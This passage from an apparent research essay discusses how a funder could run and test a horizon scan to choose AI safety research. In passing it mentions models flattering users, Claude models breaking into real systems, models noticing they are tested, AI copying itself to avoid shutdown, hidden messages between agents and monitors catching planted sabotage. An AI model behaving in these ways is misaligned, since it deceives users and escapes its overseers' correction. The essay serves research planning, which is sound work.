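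A problem that an agenda named correctly can still appear in a form that nobody planned for. *Revisited* matched three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks didn't deal with properly. For example, chatbots can learn to flatter people when they are trained to say things that users approve of, which is close to reward hacking. But someone who had spent years stopping robots from gaming their scores might not have thought to test how constant agreement affects a person in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's own tests reportedly missed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

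The table may also overstate the agendas' success with the three problems they named. Researchers had spent ten years looking for reward hacking, partly because the agenda recommended it, so they were more likely to notice and record it than a problem without a name. As with the conservation scans, nobody can count the problems that were considered and left out, so the table can't show whether the choices were better than chance.

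### What faded, and what came back

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed five problems in 2016. The 2026 Singapore report has headings for two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, and covers a third, side effects, under "unintended consequences". The other two, safe exploration and distributional shift, have no heading of their own.

One likely reason is that the technology changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that some of its problems only make sense for reinforcement learning, and in the years after it appeared, the most exciting AI systems were game players trained that way. Daniel Filan, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. By the time of the interview they expected it to look like a language model, and Filan wondered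 whether they were making the same mistake.

A problem can become relevant again after interest in it fades. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models. When Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Their failure to recognize where they were is quite close to distributional shift, so it would have been premature to drop that subject in 2023 because it was associated with robots.

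McLean's interviews also give a short list of what experts favoured just before 2024 and early that year. McLean spoke to 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, and they were most excited about three kinds of research. These are methods rather than problems, so the fair question is whether they had proved useful by 2026:

| Favoured direction | Position by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
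| Testing models from the outside | Nearly every developer does it, but models can often tell | Useful, but weakening |
| Working out how models compute their answers | Some developers use it to support other tests, but its practical advantage is unclear | Unsettled |
| Governance research | Some prominent incidents were ones that researchers had known for years how to prevent | Looks well chosen |

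The third verdict rests on Singapore AISI's explanation that market incentives had been too weak to make companies use the known methods. That suggests that better rules are needed, but it doesn't show that research on rules led to any. The second verdict could easily change. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) records that Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, after disappointing results on practical tasks. But the same team later published a more pragmatic plan for interpretability, so it was still pursuing that goal after giving up on the technique.

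The experts' list left out AI control, which means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on it. McLean's sample also lacked a whole school of thought, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the most influential groups in the field, was available for an interview. Many of McLean's interviewees criticised the institute.

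Arb Research's review acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. This bias probably affects all these lists. Unlike the Singapore lists and the leaders' survey, the review includes a rough count of who is working on what. It estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people adjust models' behaviour by correcting their outputs, while only 10 to 50 work on removing dangerous knowledge from models. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of them, so the numbers could be well off. But removing dangerous knowledge is also among the 2026 Singapore priorities for both biological security and open-weight models, so a gap that large would be worth a funder's time to check.

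## How a scan for AI safety research could be adapted and tested

A funder could run a horizon scan for AI safety research with the standard procedure, but the results would be less reliable because many of the experts know one another, AI companies keep important results private, and people disagree about which dangers are real. These problems have sensible remedies, though most of the evidence for them comes from other fields. The funder could also build a test into the scan. After about two years, the test could indicate whether the panel predicts developments better than a much cheaper list does, but not whether the panel's choices were the best use of the money.

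### Two panels from different circles

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which focuses more on present harms such as biased decisions. They analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The division is probably less strict than these figures suggest, because about half the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. Still, organisers who ask a few well-known safety researchers to suggest panellists will probably get few names from AI ethics.

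A better plan is to recruit two panels through different people, with limits on how many members share an employer or a funder. Each panel would build its own longlist and score it without seeing the other's. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reanalysed an earlier study in which two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely people were to succeed in developing malware with help from AI models of various abilities. The panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. A single panel would not have shown how much the estimates depended on the choice of experts.

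Separate longlists also give a rough estimate of how many issues both panels missed. Suppose each panel nominates 80 issues and 40 appear on both lists, so the second panel named half of the first panel's issues. If it also named half of all the issues worth naming, there are about 160 such issues. The two lists contain 120 different issues, so about 40 are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. For AI safety the true number is probably higher, because people who read the same papers tend to nominate the same issues, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

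### What people at AI companies can't say

A panel might rank a topic first without knowing that a company has already solved the problem, or tried the same approach and given up. Panellists from that company may know this but not be allowed to say so. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are one example of this secrecy.

Panellists could attach a code to each score to show whether they had relied on private information or knew something relevant that they couldn't use. One trusted person would collect the codes and publish only totals, since a code from a panel's only OpenAI employee would reveal something. Nobody seems to have tested this. The nearest precedent is the British government scanning programme that Garnett and colleagues describe, which recorded the source, date and type of evidence behind each insight. The codes would show the funder which topics to ask companies about before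 paying for anything, though they wouldn't reveal the hidden results.

AI forecasters might help later. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute expects that policy researchers will be able to give these systems confidential documents. A company could then publish a forecast based on its private results without releasing the results, although outsiders could not check the reasoning.

### Rankings by view

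Discussion probably won't settle the disagreement about AI's dangers, even if it lasts much longer than a two-day workshop. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 sceptics and concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe hardly moved, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

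An organiser could ask panellists about their timelines and their view of the main dangers before they score anything, then publish a separate ranking for each camp. With 25 panellists, each camp might have only eight or ten people, so small differences within a ranking would mean little.

The same project suggests also asking whether research on each topic could change anyone's mind. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mostly about alignment, whereas the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A ranking by severity would miss this reason to fund such tests. However, one of the best questions was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups. The concerned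 participants also came through staff at the project's funder and the effective altruism community, so other worried experts might have chosen different questions.

A scan could also give more weight to panellists who do well on test questions. Experts told the committee behind the National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) that this improves estimates of risk in many fields. This weighting wouldn't resolve the dispute about catastrophe, because participants' short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their long-range views.

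### Money that changes the outcome

If a funder pays for whatever the panel chooses, researchers will publish more on those topics whether or not the panel chose well. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who received American energy grants with a matched group. After funding, the recipients' work moved closer to the subject of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that tries to draw newcomers into clean energy, and smaller for general calls.

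*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, reports a different result for Norway and Switzerland, where grants for particular topics didn't clearly shift researchers' work more than open grants did. RoRI thinks the effect depends on the programme, which may explain the difference. AI safety is a small field, so one large funder could probably shift its research a lot.

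To limit the effect of its own spending on the test, a funder with $10 million could spend $8 million on the panel's choices. Another $1 million would go by lottery to topics that the panel had considered worth funding but hadn't chosen, and the last $1 million would pay for work on topics that nobody had nominated. If the lottery grants were the same size as the others, more money couldn't explain why the chosen topics did better.

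The best recent evidence on lotteries comes from Austria. In *Funding high-risk research* (Vingre), an evaluator describes the 1000 Ideas programme, where a jury picks the proposals that deserve funding and a draw decides which of them get it. Compared with ordinary grants, the results depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty. Citations of the funded work also varied more, with more failures and more big successes. About a quarter of the award holders said they had missed their original aims.

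Vingre takes the failures as a sign that the programme funds truly risky projects, which seems reasonable. But if both success and failure count as good results, the programme needs another way to show that it is working. Besides using a lottery, it differs from ordinary grants in that applications are anonymous and the grants are small, at €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. These features may explain some of the observed differences.

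A lottery can also serve as a randomised trial, but one funder would rarely make enough grants. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a New Zealand lottery for health research funding this way, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Even if half of the panel's chosen projects succeeded and only a fifth of the lottery projects did, a funder would need about 40 projects of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Several funders could pool their grants to reach that number. A lottery would still help a single funder by keeping one list from controlling the whole budget.

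### When to scan again

The Singapore list needed substantial changes after 13 months, so a five-year cycle would be far too slow. Running a full workshop every few months would exhaust the panel. The National Academies distinguish continuous scanning, scans at regular intervals and scans on demand. For AI safety, an on-demand scan with triggers set in advance looks most practical. The organiser could call a short online session when:

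- the panel's median timeline moves by more than a year
- a development that the panel rejected as unlikely happens
- a company reports a type of incident that isn't on the longlist
- a year passes without any of these

Without agreed triggers for a new scan, organisers may call one whenever their favourite topic is in the news. Short sessions seem feasible, since the expert panel LEAP already runs monthly, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Each session should also include about ten old items on which nothing has changed. If the scores for those items still move a lot, much of the movement in the other scores is noise.

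AI panels could run between sessions. A three-round Delphi survey usually takes three to four months, while Lorenz and Fritz can repeat their simulated version whenever new evidence comes in. When they reran a study of melting ice sheets with newer observations, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11–28%. But their AI panels differed most from human experts on distant dates and open-ended quantities, which are common in horizon scans. At first, a shift in the AI panel's answers should prompt people to look again, but should not by itself change the ranking.

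### Turning topics into forecasts

Before the final vote, the organiser would need to attach at least one dated indicator to every topic, so that someone can later check it. These are invented examples:

| Topic | Indicator | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden messages between AI agents | A company reports a case outside a test | End of 2027 |
| Monitoring AI agents | Two leading companies publish tests in which a monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage | End of 2028 |
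| Finding out what a model is aiming for | Outside researchers identify the planted goal in 8 of 10 models without being told it | End of 2031 |

The indicator for hidden messages would show whether a problem had arisen, while the other two would show whether research had made progress. Each topic should have one indicator of each kind, because a panel can be right about a danger and wrong about how to deal with it.

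Organisers wouldn't have to write all the indicators themselves. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) is a long list of questions on alignment, regulation, military uses, general warning signs and other subjects. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to identify earlier events whose outcomes would be most informative about long-term risk from AI. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then put questions about four of the most informative events to the public. McCaslin and colleagues' project involved 21 AI experts and ran from May 2022 to October 2023, so a funder would need a much quicker version.

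Small errors in wording can ruin a forecast. In one LEAP question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first reported as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, they corrected the report after readers objected. Before anyone forecasts a question, someone outside the panel should therefore make up some results and try to answer the question from them.

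Panellists could also give two probabilities for each research indicator, one if the funder pays for the work and one if it doesn't. The gap between them is the panel's estimate of what the grant would achieve. Normally, only one of the two forecasts for each topic could be checked. If the funder chose topics by lottery, the funded topics would test the "if funded" forecasts and the unfunded topics would test the "if not funded" ones. The comparison would still need many topics, but it would address the funder's decision more directly than any hit rate.

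### Scoring the forecasts

The organiser can score the panel's probabilities by the Brier rule, where lower is better:

B = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is each of the n stated probabilities and o is the outcome, 1 or 0.

The rule rewards panellists for stating the probabilities they believe. If someone believes an event has probability p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. A panellist who thinks a favourite danger has a 30% chance but says 60% to attract funding expects to score 0.09 worse. This matters only if panellists care about their scores, so the organiser should publish the scores or attach a small prize to them.

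A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose the panel forecasts 20 events and two of them happen:

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 10% for all 20 | 0.090 |
| Careful panel | 60% for four events, including both that happened, and 5% for the other 16 | 0.054 |
| Excitable panel | 60% for ten events, including both that happened, and 5% for the other ten | 0.161 |

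For the careful panel, the sum is (2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 16 × 0.0025) / 20 = 0.054, which is 40% better than forecasting the base rate every time. The excitable panel spotted the same two events but did much worse than someone who knew only that about one event in ten happens, though its score looks respectable next to the 0.25 for always saying 50%. In a real test nobody knows the base rate in advance, so the organiser would have to write down an estimate before the test starts.

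The Brier score is a poor measure of forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance is 2% and a panel forecasts 0.1%, the panel understates the danger twentyfold, but its expected score is only 0.0004 worse than if it had forecast 2%. A good Brier score on everyday indicators is therefore weak evidence that a panel can forecast the risks many AI safety funders care about most.

### Rejected items, outside judges and a rival list

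Rejected items are easy to keep. Garnett and colleagues stored issues their experts had found implausible and included them in later scans. To test the scan, the organiser would also give each rejected item an indicator and check it on the same dates as those for the selected items.

A panel might, for example, choose 15 items from a longlist of 88. If six of the 15 had happened and mattered five years later, along with 11 of the 73 rejected items, the rates would be 40% and 15%. A random choice would do at least as well only about 4% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if several of the six had a common cause, as the four surprising AI results in the 2022 tournament did.

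Whether something "mattered" is a judgement, and the people who ran the scan shouldn't make it. Outsiders could instead compare items two at a time, as 105 experts did with research ideas written by language models in *Ideation Arena* (2026). This avoids the problem of some judges scoring everything generously. If each of 45 items appeared in ten comparisons, 15 judges would make only 15 choices each. The organiser would still need to recruit them carefully, because even a large group can be weighted towards one field. In *Ideation Arena*, 89 of the experts listed language processing as a main area and 16 listed planning and symbolic AI.

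Judges must not know which items the panel chose. In a small field they will soon find out if the funder publishes the list. The organiser could delay publication until after the first round of judging, and use judges from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, for later rounds. Rewriting all the items in one style would also help hide which ones the panel chose.

The pool for judging should include items from a rival list that took less effort than a workshop, because beating a random choice isn't enough to justify a workshop. The National Academies suggest a similar comparison with other tools. One possible rival is a review by a single person, such as the one Michael Dickens spent three months on for the think tank Rethink Priorities. That review covered 34 areas and 77 organisations, and recommended repeated fast scans of the field. Dickens soon narrowed the search to AI-risk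 advocacy and AI's effects on animals, partly because he seemed most likely to find something promising there. A lone reviewer's list will depend heavily on choices like that, though Dickens explains them in this review.

A language model could produce another rival list in an afternoon. One model's answers in several expert roles should not be treated as several opinions. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one model different expert roles, its estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after a round of feedback. Different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points, and by 4.4 after feedback. The organiser should therefore use several models, and should save their lists before the workshop starts. Testing the models on past events would be quicker, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcomes often leaks into such tests.

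### What the results could show, and when

| Test | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels | Whether their lists match, which is known at once | Whether repeat scans change for good reasons | Which panel's separate choices did better |
| Dated forecasts | Obvious errors, from a few results | Whether the panel beats the base rate and the rival lists | Whether it can also forecast further ahead |
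| Rejected items | Early surprises | A first estimate of the base rate | Whether chosen items mattered more often |
| Outside judges | Whether they prefer the panel's list on paper | Whether funded projects have produced anything useful | Whether that work still looks valuable |
| Lottery | Whether good applicants exist for rejected topics | Whether projects met their first aims | A rough comparison with chosen projects, if funders pool their grants |

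The two-year results are probably the most useful. RoRI's *The Experimental Research Funder's Handbook* says that the effects of funding methods on research take several years to appear, which fits the last column. But anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would get the five-year results after the most important decisions. They would have to rely on the comparison between panels and the early forecasts.

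This plan relies partly on a scan's hit rate, which experts who spoke to the National Academies committee called an inappropriate measure because people may act on a warning and prevent the predicted outcome. The organiser can reduce this problem by recording what people did about each warning and by scoring indicators that the funder can't easily affect.

Even if every test went well, nobody would know what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The panel would have beaten only the rivals the organiser chose, and a better topic might not have been on any of the lists. A few years without a catastrophe also wouldn't show that the research had prevented one.

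### Other ways to choose research

The cost of a scan depends on whether the experts charge. Lorenz and Fritz put their fees at up to several hundred dollars an hour. At $300, 25 people working for two eight-hour days would cost $120,000, and the second panel would double that. This is reasonable for a $10 million programme but not for a $500,000 one. The main alternatives provide different things:

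| Method | What a funder gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scan | Topics it may not have considered | No teams, plans or prices |
| Roadmap | The steps and equipment needed to reach a goal | People must first agree on the goal |
| Forecasting tournament | Probabilities for dated events | No direct estimate of what research is worth |
| Open call | Projects with a team and a budget | Only work that somebody already wants to do |
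| Programme manager | Quick decisions and close follow-up | One person's blind spots |

Roadmaps suit fields like Antarctic science, where people broadly agree on the questions and need ships, power supplies and data links. In AI safety, they would work best for narrow goals, such as giving outside researchers secure access to companies' models.

Forecasting tournaments can be fairly cheap. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one with a $50,000 prize pool, which excludes the cost of staff and of the ten professional forecasters who served as a benchmark. Their value to funders is disputed. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that forecasting still gets tens of millions of dollars a year mainly because it has become part of the culture of effective altruism. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work has informed AI companies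 and governments, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public example, the 2022 tournament partly inspired a large funder to launch a funding call for better AI benchmarks. This is only one case, and nobody has shown that the call was a good use of money.

An advantage of open calls is that researchers work out for themselves what they could do and what it would cost. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The project had £27 million available, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Applying takes a lot of researchers' time, about eleven working years in total if each initial application took three days. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so other funders can't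 count on it to keep finding proposals for them.

A call can also include a lottery among the proposals that pass a quality check. After the British Academy introduced one for its small grants, applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. About 60% passed the check and went into the draw. A funder trying to reach people outside the usual circles may welcome the extra applicants, but it would also have more proposals to read.

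Programme managers are the hardest option to evaluate. Agencies modelled on the US defence agency DARPA, including ARPA-E, let individual managers shape programmes and stop projects that aren't working. Popp and colleagues' finding suggests that such an agency can draw scientists to a new topic, but it doesn't separate the managers' influence from the rest of the programme or show that they chose good topics. In AI safety, a well-connected manager could call a company, learn that it had already solved a problem and move the money the same week, which a panel that meets once a year can't do. But the manager would probably belong to the same circles as the experts, and would have no second panel to disagree with. Asking managers to write dated forecasts for the projects they fund and reject would take very little effort, and would let the funder compare the managers with a panel.
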